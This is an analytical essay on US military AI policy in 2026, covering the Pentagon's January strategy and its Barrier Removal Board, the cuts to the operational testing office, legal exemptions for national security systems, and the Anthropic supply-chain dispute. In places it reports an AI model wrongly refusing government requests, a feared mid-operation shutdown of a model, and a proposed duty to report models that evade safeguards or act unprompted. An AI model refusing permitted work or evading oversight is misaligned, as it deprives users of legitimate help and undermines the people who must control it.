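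The policy requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is meant to keep commanders from losing a tool in the middle of an operation, and an unapproved change could also make earlier test results worthless. But the same clause could apply to a developer that wants to withdraw a model after finding a dangerous fault. It could also affect companies that restrict how customers use their models, the issue in Anthropic's litigation with the Pentagon. If a company can lose all its national security contracts for holding models back too often, it has less reason to look for faults that would require it to hold one back.

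### Acceleration or removal of safeguards

The administration reads NSPM-11 as speeding up adoption while keeping assurance in place. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), emphasises robust, controllable systems and clear accountability. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is also favourable. The memorandum's text supports this reading because it makes testing mandatory and keeps commanders answerable for following the law. Replacing bad tools sooner can also make soldiers and civilians safer.

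Critics focus mainly on what the memorandum removed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from governance to speed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* finds both merits and gaps, and considers what Congress should do next.

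The critics' reading of the rules that applied from June is more accurate than the administration's. Previously, an inspector could ask an agency for the written assessment of a particular high-impact system or, if there was none, for the waiver. NSPM-11 does not itself require either document. The earlier bans are also gone, and those in NSPM-11 are narrower, covering censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. A strict replacement policy could restore most of the lost safeguards, which would make the administration's reading fair.

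The Department of Homeland Security has gone further in one respect, as its revised directive allows the chief AI officer to waive any requirement, including a ban on a particular use, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must consult the relevant officials and document the technical and operational reasons, and the waiver must comply with the law and government-wide policy. The directive also covers the department's intelligence offices and national security systems. Government-wide policy has been a weaker limit for those systems since Trump rescinded NSM-25.

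### Where the civilian rules stop

The American rules for civilian agencies are in memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, issued in April 2025. Agencies must test high-impact AI systems and assess their likely effects before using them. M-25-21 exempts national security systems, which a statute defines mostly by function. They include systems for intelligence, military command and weapons, but not for routine administration such as payroll. A program that screens job applicants at the Pentagon may therefore need an assessment under M-25-21, while one that helps choose targets does not.

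The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption in Article 2(3) covers private contractors as well as government bodies. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the legislators had little room to regulate these systems. If a police force later adopts a military system, the Act applies to that use.

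The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence. Countries also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights obligations.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and similar content, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service, so a military exemption is unnecessary. The Chinese military may have its own testing rules, but outsiders know little about them.

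| Rule | What it leaves out | What decides whether a system is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Semi-autonomous and some defensive weapons; software that is not a weapon | Who selects the target, and for what purpose |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | National security systems | The system's function |
| EU AI Act | Exclusively military, defence or security uses | The purpose of supply or use |
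| Council of Europe convention | Defence; national security if a country chooses | The activity |
| China's generative AI rules | Anything not offered to the public | The audience |

A published list of an AI system's weaknesses would help an enemy, which is a good reason to keep a civilian regulator away from weapons. But that justifies secret assessment by people with clearance, as at the nuclear weapons laboratories, rather than no assessment at all.

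When a military buys a commercial model that is also sold to civilians, the EU's rules still apply to the model for the civilian market, despite these exemptions. But an assessment of civilian uses may reveal little about how well the model identifies targets in poor images under jamming.

### What no official may waive

An official cannot waive the law of war by citing urgency or military necessity, because the states that agreed its rules already allowed for necessity when they wrote them. Attackers must distinguish between combatants and civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

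The law of war is hard to follow without testing weapons, although it does not prescribe a number of tests. A commander who does not know how often a weapon mistakes a bus for an army truck cannot judge whether an attack would cause excessive harm. A 1977 treaty, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. The United States has not ratified it and reviews its weapons under the Pentagon's own directives. A future secretary of defense could therefore weaken the review procedure but could not change the law that reviewers apply.

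American statutes also limit what officials can waive. The Pentagon's January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements, but not those set by statute, such as operational tests of major weapons before full production. Some statutes contain their own exceptions, like the coastal law that Bush used for the sonar exercises. Others only state an aim. For example, Congress declared in its defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but attached no penalty.

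The law of war also gives little protection to the soldiers who operate a weapon. A drone that is likely to explode in its launcher and kill its crew may still be lawful to use against an enemy. Testing and safety rules protect the crew, but officials can waive many of those rules.

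## The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 and the testing of military AI

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth signed the strategy that created the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements that Congress has not written into law. The Board meets every month and can take up any AI project in the Pentagon, whereas the W88 exception applied to one warhead. For most military AI, few of the testing rules come from statute, so the Board can waive most of them.

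### Seven projects and their deadlines

The strategy is a six-page memorandum to senior commanders and officials. In it, Hegseth launches seven projects meant to set the pace for the rest of the military.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, help plan campaigns and manage battles, up to the strike itself |
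| Ender's Foundry | Faster and better combat simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Deterring adversaries with changing pressure instead of a fixed posture |
| GenAI.mil | Leading commercial AI models for three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work |

Each project has a single leader, who reports monthly to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The intended users had to give a first demonstration within six months, by 9 July. Each service, combatant command and defence agency also had to name at least three projects to follow soon after.

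The monthly reports focus on speed. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which coordinates the Pentagon's AI work, measures how quickly each project deploys and updates its software, and ranks the larger group of projects by speed and impact. It also measures how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions, and these figures will largely decide which projects get money. The Department of War memorandum does not ask anyone to count errors, accidents or near misses, though a dangerous tool might score badly on mission impact. A project leader who spends two months fixing a fault will look slow, and the report will not show any accident that the fix prevented.

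Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He has a point, since a newer model is often more reliable than the one it replaces, but it can also fail in new ways, and 30 days is a short time to find those failures.

The memorandum lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to remove, along with obstacles in contracting, hiring and data sharing. It also requires officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. Three days later, in a speech at SpaceX's Texas headquarters, Hegseth said the Pentagon now treats such barriers as "operational risks", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

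Michael's office runs the Board. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a companion memorandum makes him the Pentagon's only chief technology officer and creates a separate group to remove obstacles to innovation. Michael therefore has a conflict of interest similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's, because he receives the speed reports, is responsible for the pace of innovation, and oversees the body that decides which tests a project may skip.

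Hegseth justifies this by calling slowness riskier than "imperfect alignment", a term he does not define. The term appears in a paragraph about speed, so he may have meant disagreement between offices as well as the behaviour of AI models. On either reading, he made one judgement for every project before anyone had assessed them. That judgement may be right for a tool that drafts supply orders but wrong for one that proposes targets.

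### How the military normally tests a system

In developmental testing, engineers who are still working on a design check whether each part meets its specification and fix what does not. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system under realistic conditions, often against a mock enemy. This can reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, such as a radio that meets its specification but is useless to a tired soldier wearing gloves.

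Before it can run on a government network, software also needs an authorization to operate, which an official grants after a security review. The review mainly covers whether an enemy could break in or steal data, so a model can pass it and still give wrong answers.

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. The president appoints the director and the Senate confirms the choice. Under the U.S. Code section *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president may dismiss the director but must tell both houses of Congress why. The director's office, known as DOT&E, says it chooses which programmes to oversee, approves their test plans and analyses the data independently. The armed services carry out most of the tests.

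The law gives the director real power over major weapons. Under the U.S. Code's *Test and Evaluation*, the Pentagon may build only a small first batch of a major weapon until operational testing is complete, and a computer simulation alone does not count as operational testing. The director must approve the test plan in writing beforehand and report afterwards whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The contractor's employees may not help run the tests, except in jobs they would also do in war.

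Congress must receive the same report that the director gives the secretary, who may add comments but cannot change it. This makes it hard for anyone to lower the report's estimate of the danger before Congress sees it.

The director's office has added a manual for AI, DoDM 5000.101. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney 2026) describes it from the viewpoint of a Navy officer who works on acquisition. Testers examine the model by itself, then as part of a larger system, and finally while its users operate it. They must use data that the contractor did not train the model on, because a model that does well on familiar examples may do badly on new ones. Programme managers must also watch for falling performance after deployment. One gap is that the manual does not require testers to attack the model as an enemy would, for instance by feeding it inputs designed to mislead it.

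| Step | Main source of the requirement | Can the Board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | Mostly policy | Mostly yes |
| Operational testing of a major weapon before full production | Statute | No |
| Operational testing of smaller systems | Mostly policy | Mostly yes |
| The manual on testing AI | Policy | Yes |
| Authorization to operate | Policy, under statutes on computer security | The procedure, but not the duty to protect the network |

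The Board's power also overlaps with the waiver procedure in Directive 3000.09. The memorandum does not specify whether the Board could waive the directive's senior review.

### Most AI falls outside the statute

The statutory test applies to major weapon systems and to parts of the ballistic missile defence system. A commercial chatbot is neither, even if officers use it to plan an attack. A program that ranks targets may also fall outside the statute if the Pentagon buys it as a service or adds it to an existing network. Testing of such systems depends mostly on policies that the Board can waive.

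Even for a major weapon, the law restricts mass production more than use. The Pentagon may send a weapon into operation before the full-production decision, and the director must then report as soon as practicable. The production limit still restricts the use of missiles, because the military has only a few until production increases. It doesn't restrict software in the same way, because a model that works on one network can be copied to a thousand computers the next day.

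The 30-day target puts the most pressure on authorizations to operate. Courtney finds that the services routinely take three to six months or more to approve software. The Army may need a separate assessment for each setting, such as an office network or a computer in the field. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says the longest waits are two years, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. His office is trying out AI agents that do some of the compliance paperwork.

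Much of this delay does little for safety. If the Air Force has certified a program that predicts engine failures, the Navy can still test it again for ships' turbines without accepting or even reading the Air Force's evidence. Courtney criticises the Board for dealing with such obstacles case by case. He proposes standing rules: an automated check within 72 hours for low-risk office tools, a 15-day review for tools such as logistics planners that another service has certified, and the full process for targeting and autonomous weapons. These rules would be much better than a general power to waive requirements, because they would save the most time on tools whose errors do the least harm and would let project leaders know the required tests in advance.

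### Fewer people to watch the tests

Hegseth had already cut the director's office in late May 2025, when he ordered it to drop "any non-statutory or redundant functions" and keep 30 civilian posts, according to the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office had 94 people, 82 of them civilians. Most of its contract staff, between 100 and 200 people, also had to leave.

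Hegseth argued that the office slowed the delivery of good weapons and that the cuts would save about $300 million a year. That is a few hundredths of one percent of the defence budget. Critics quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* feared that the Pentagon would lose a neutral judge of its weapons.

The reorganization added a technical director and a team for space and strategic weapons, but GAO later found that it had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the testing of 173 weapon systems. The office went from 82 civilians, or one for about every two systems, to 30, or one for nearly six, and some of those 30 do administrative work. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) gives a starting figure of 126 because it counts authorized civilian positions rather than the people in them. It also quotes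 GAO on the loss of senior civilians who had dealt with the services' weapons chiefs on "more equal standing".

The staff cuts weakened the director's office without changing the law. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139* notes that the director must have enough staff and funding, but Congress set no number. The director still has to approve every major test plan and write every report. With a quarter of the authorized civilian staff, the director can do both by reading less of the evidence, and the reports may look much the same.

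Congress's defence act for 2026 speeds up authorizations to operate and creates an alternative testing pathway for new weapons, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Fostering Innovation & Technology*. Unlike the Board, Congress can therefore relax the statutory tests. How much the pathway weakens those tests will depend on which programmes use it and whether the director still reviews the results.

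The same act adds duties outside the Board's authority. The Pentagon must write a security policy for AI covering threats such as tampering and model theft. It also had until June 2026 to form a team to assess AI models, with standards for performance, testing, security and ethical use. LawAI, a legal research group, counts this model assessment among the act's most important AI provisions. The standards are not due until June 2027, about 17 months after Hegseth set his 30-day target.

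### What has happened since January

GenAI.mil is the most visible of the seven projects. It opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini, and Hegseth announced in January that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join it. Staff soon went from asking questions to building AI agents, and the Pentagon created more than 100,000 of them in the first five months of 2026, according to ARI's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can’t Attract & Keep It*. No office could run a field trial on each agent, and most probably do harmless paperwork, but someone still has to find the few that could do serious damage.

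In May the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks, where it had previously authorized one frontier developer. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) support much of the strategy and think the removal of old barriers was overdue. But they argue that the Pentagon has not added the evaluators, laboratories and lawyers needed to evaluate AI as quickly as it now adopts it.

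The Pentagon also missed its July deadline for the first project demonstrations, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and by mid-August had said nothing about the projects' status. The delay could be a good sign if testers found faults and the leaders stopped to fix them, but it could also mean that the projects were badly run. Outsiders cannot tell which, and some of the work is secret.

The Board's record is just as hard to judge, because no individual waiver from it was publicly known by early December. It may have mostly waived duplicate forms, or it may have excused a targeting system from trials. A list of its waivers, giving the type of system, the rule waived and the reason, would show which, and much of that list could be made public without helping an enemy.

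Secrecy about military AI predates this strategy. The CDAO's *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) explains that a statute exempts the Pentagon from the public inventory of AI uses that other agencies must keep. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* finds that even basic facts are missing about which systems the Pentagon is adopting and whether they work safely. GAO's October survey of ten AI projects is one of the few pieces of outside evidence.

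Kane and Chaudhry report that during the air campaign against Iran in early 2026, American forces used Anthropic's model Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Claude was on classified networks before the January memorandum, so the 30-day rule did not put it there. No public figures show how often its proposals were wrong or how many errors officers caught.

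The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could become another body that tests weapons, or another buyer that wants them quickly. Vincent reports that its organisers, led by the former energy trader Owen West, intended to discuss acquisition powers with Congress by the end of December. Hegseth wants the command to have some of the powers of a separate armed service. The services have their own agencies for operational testing, which matter most for weapons that cost too little to count as major programmes, as many small drones will. If the new command is to buy such drones itself, Congress should decide who will test them before giving it the power to buy them.

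### A warning about an Army prototype

An Army project that predates the strategy shows what an authorization review can find. In July 2025 the Army awarded a contract worth about $100 million for a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control to a team led by the defence company Anduril, with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. The system is meant to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and to let them use AI and other software on shared data.

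On 5 September the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, wrote an internal memo calling the prototype "very high risk". Breaking Defense and Reuters reported on the memo in early October. Chiulli found that the Army could not control who saw which data, track what users did, or verify that the software was secure. Any authorized user could reach all the applications and data, regardless of clearance or need. Some outside companies' applications had not been through an Army security review. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

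The faults were serious because the system puts so much information in one place. An enemy who stole one soldier's login might have seen much of a division's plans, and without records of users' actions, the Army might never have known.

Anduril replied that the memo described an out-of-date version. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of the normal process of finding and fixing weaknesses, and the Army said it had dealt with the worst ones. The Army kept the programme and continued trying out the system with troops.

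On the public evidence, the Army did not override the safety assessment. An assessor described the danger in a memo while the system was still a prototype, and the engineers responded. Prototypes are expected to have faults, and fixing them within weeks counts in favour of rapid development. But the Army itself reported the repairs, and no independent retest is public. The public also learned of the risk only because somebody leaked the memo.

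Four months later, Hegseth listed authorizations to operate among the blockers. The strategy does not forbid an official in Chiulli's position from still writing the same memo, but she would know that a project leader could take the dispute to a board whose purpose is to remove delays.

### Whether field use can replace testing

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law professor at George Washington University, argues that the strategy shifts the burden of justification. Officials once had to justify leaving out a required check. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), she writes that someone must now justify and negotiate oversight, and she links this partly to the "any lawful use" clause in AI contracts. In an interview (Kirkland, *Professor*, 2026), she also points out that the memorandum mentions no compensating controls, which replace part of the protection that a waiver removes.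 For example, a unit that skips field trials might limit the tool to 50 users, check every output by hand and let the permission expire after 90 days.

The Pentagon responds that delays also kill people. In WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026), Michael describes an American commander with 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a laser that shoots down drones while soldiers sleep. He says the military is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk.

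The examples are good arguments for building such weapons but weaker arguments for cutting their tests. Nobody can correct a machine's mistake in 90 seconds, so testers have to find it beforehand. The laser must also avoid a friendly helicopter.

Hegseth also argues that use in the field is a form of testing. The memorandum calls for "continuous field experimentation", with feedback in days, and requires criteria for robust experiments. Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) describes the approach as a "test, fail, adjust" culture. Troops do find problems that engineers miss, and waiting for a perfect laboratory test would be foolish.

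How well this works depends on how common an error is and how much harm it does. Suppose a targeting tool proposes a wrong target 1% of the time. If testers run it on 300 independent past cases with known answers, the chance of seeing at least one error is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

That might take a few days. If the military instead used the tool for 13,000 strikes, the number in the Iran campaign, it would propose about 130 wrong targets, and officers would have to catch every one. The 1% error rate is hypothetical, but the comparison holds for any fairly common error.

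The Pentagon's argument for learning from field use is stronger when errors are rare. Testers would need about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 10,000 uses, and staff using GenAI.mil might get through that many in a day. This would reveal the error only if staff noticed and reported it, but a wrong summary of a travel policy does little harm in the meantime. Field use is therefore a good way to test office tools, but it should not be the first check on a tool that selects targets.

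Success with office work is also weak evidence of how well a model will do other tasks. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark, HalluLens, on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those models are now old and newer ones may do better, but the wide range is a reason not to judge a model by its average performance. Kane and Chaudhry add that operators who don't trust a hastily tested tool will avoid it, so the Pentagon would gain nothing from deploying it early.

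Competition makes these distinctions harder to keep. Annett and Giordano (2026), writing from the National Defense University, warn in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that rivalry can reduce an institution's tolerance for deep evaluation. ARI argues that the Pentagon is openly choosing speed and capability over reliability. The memorandum describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future". Wartime shortcuts are easier to defend when they are temporary, but Hegseth has set no date for a return to the normal rules.

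The strategy is missing controls, as Tillipman argues, but the Pentagon is right that much of its old process wasted time. The strategy would be easier to defend if every waiver included a page with a short estimate of the risk, a named official's signature and an expiry date. A team that can update a model within days could write that page in an afternoon, so the requirement would cause little delay.

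### A Senate bill on frontier models

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would require large AI suppliers to tell the Pentagon more about their models. The bill's name reflects Banks's concern with spies and theft, while Gillibrand stresses the danger of deploying powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails". *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the bill's terms.

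The bill would give the defence secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to disclose their security measures, who can access a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), and cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took unprompted actions. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report dangerous behaviour or a serious vulnerability once they knew it was material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

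These reports could reveal faults that testers would have no time to find on a 30-day deployment schedule. In this case, security concerns would lead to more scrutiny of AI. But the bill relies on companies to report on themselves, and its security guidance is voluntary. A developer can describe how its model behaved in the company's own tests, but may know little about how the model performs on a classified targeting network. The Pentagon would still have to test that itself, and would need enough qualified staff to read the reports and act on them. If Congress passes the bill, the Barrier Removal Board will not be able to waive the reporting requirement.

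## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

Hegseth's January memorandum requires every Pentagon contract for AI services to let the military use the model for any lawful purpose, even if the developer's own policy prohibits it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes that let the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. A court in California struck down one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other in September. Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon by itself.

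### Anthropic's original terms

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic obtained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

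Anthropic trains Claude to follow human intentions. On the commercial version, separate software also monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, this software could only record risk scores, which Anthropic could not see.

Customers also agree to a usage policy. The policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not see what the military asked the model to do.

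### The demand for any lawful use

In September 2025 the Pentagon began to insist on "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The two sides were discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil at the time. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary whose office runs the Barrier Removal Board.

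The clause replaces the developer's list of forbidden uses with a reference to the law, so its effect depends on what the law forbids. No American statute bans autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 governs them, but it is only a policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. A use could therefore violate current policy and still be lawful under the contract.

Amodei argued that the law on surveillance also has gaps, because it was not written to address kinds of surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully buy more records of people's movements and purchases than its staff could ever read, and a model could combine them into a profile of each person.

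### A technical claim and a claim about rights

Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for its two refusals. On autonomous weapons, Amodei said Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given how serious a mistake could be. In an email of 15 January, he based the company's proposals on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". This is a safety assessment in the ordinary sense, because tests could show it to be wrong and a better model could make it out of date.

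Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance is mainly a judgement about rights. Amodei said in a public statement that AI can in a few cases "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". A perfectly accurate model would make this problem worse, because it would make surveillance more effective. Testers could, however, check Anthropic's smaller technical concern, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

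A supplier has much more authority on the technical claim than on the claim about rights. Its engineers know how the model fails, but they have no more right than other citizens to decide how far the state may watch people, which is normally a matter for Congress and the courts. A company may still decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers wrong, as long as the buyer is free to go elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

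Anthropic's technical claim also had weaknesses. The company was judging its own product and had built its reputation on caution. Lin's order describes Anthropic's views on Claude's limits but gives no error rate for any particular weapon. The claim is also very broad, since autonomous weapons differ widely. A model could be unfit for a drone hunting vehicles in a city but good enough for a gun firing at missiles over open sea.

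### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that none would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The law firm Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) notes that these threats conflict, since the designation would treat the company as a danger to national security while using the Act would treat its product as essential to it.

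Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to order such a boycott.

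The Pentagon completed the paperwork after the announcement. Michael's four-page memorandum on the risk is dated 2 March, the next working day, and Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

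The Pentagon also allowed exemptions for mission-critical use of the same models, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. If a supplier might poison its software, a commander should want to replace it first in the most important missions. The exemptions make more sense if officials trusted the version they had already tested and objected mainly to Anthropic's terms.

### The Pentagon's case

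The Pentagon's first argument is about democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. In MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, acting attorney general Todd Blanche says that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department, "not a tech company". If each supplier of radios, satellites and software could forbid certain missions, a commander would have to check dozens of private policies before acting, and the companies could change those policies between wars.

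Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a careful version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a research group close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier staying inside a critical system while reserving control over lawful uses of that system.

The Pentagon also argues that a tool that may refuse in combat is a hazard. Soldiers who rely on a model to detect incoming missiles could die if it declines a request at the wrong moment. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation if it thought someone had crossed its limits. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon, in a meeting on 4 December, to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. If his account is accurate, the proposal was bad, because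 nobody could run a missile defence that way.

The Pentagon cited two incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. The record does not show whether the concern was technical, legal or moral. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

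The argument that refusals can be a hazard is sound in principle, because a wrongful refusal is a malfunction like any other. But it applies less to the two limits in dispute than to the model's training. With a written ban on autonomous weapons, a commander knows months ahead not to build a weapon around Claude. A model can still refuse unexpectedly even if its maker has accepted any lawful use. Testers can check for unexpected refusals in the same way as they check for wrong targets.

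### Did the Pentagon answer the technical claim?

The clause overrode both of Anthropic's refusals because it does not distinguish between them. On surveillance, the Pentagon answered that the law should set the limit. That is the right kind of answer to a question about rights, though many people will find it inadequate where the law is old.

The Pentagon gave no comparable answer on reliability. Hegseth did not dispute Anthropic's concerns at the February meeting, and Michael's memorandum instead addressed whether the company might interfere with its own software. No public Pentagon document estimates how often Claude would pick a wrong target or sets an acceptable error rate. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that 17 former national security officials made a similar criticism in a court brief, writing that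 a lawful process would have considered the specific risks of the two uses Anthropic refused.

The Pentagon can reasonably reply that accepting the clause would not have put Claude in control of a weapon. Directive 3000.09 would still have applied to any such weapon, and the military knows far more than Anthropic about how its weapons work in battle. On this view, the Pentagon refused to let a supplier decide the technical question in advance and would decide it later with better evidence.

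The strength of that reply depends on the state of the Pentagon's own checks. By February, the Pentagon had cut its independent test office and set up the Barrier Removal Board. A developer's refusal is a crude safeguard, but the Pentagon demanded its removal while also weakening the more precise ones.

This was not strictly an override, because no rule required Anthropic's assessment and no public evidence shows that the military has used Claude to run a weapon without human control. But the dispute may have a lasting effect on future assessments. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks of their technology. Engineers should be able to tell a customer that a model confuses ambulances with trucks without worrying that their employer will lose every defence contract.

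### Two supply-chain laws

Hegseth used two statutes with similar wording. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of title 10, in 2010 because it was worried about malicious code and counterfeit parts in a global technology industry. The section lets the secretary exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

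| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court that heard the case | Federal district court in California | U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
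| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Congress attached safeguards to section 3252. The secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

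Secrecy could weaken these safeguards. Lawfare, a legal publication, discusses a provision that bars court review when the government limits disclosure of its decision, but argues that Anthropic had several ways to get review despite it. The government filed its whole record publicly, which revealed how thin the record was.

### The California ruling

Lin had blocked the government's actions in March while the case continued. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

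She also held that section 3252 did not cover Anthropic. The law is aimed at hidden acts by an adversary, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of such measures. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude instead, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

The under secretary for intelligence should have written the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganization. That may explain the change, but it meant that the official who wanted the clause also judged how dangerous the company was for refusing it. He wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

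Lin examined the technical facts about sabotage fairly closely. Anthropic's witnesses explained that a deployed model does not change by itself and that the company cannot alter it or shut it down inside military systems. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before anyone installs it. The government offered no evidence against this. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but his second declaration a week later discussed only the danger of updates.

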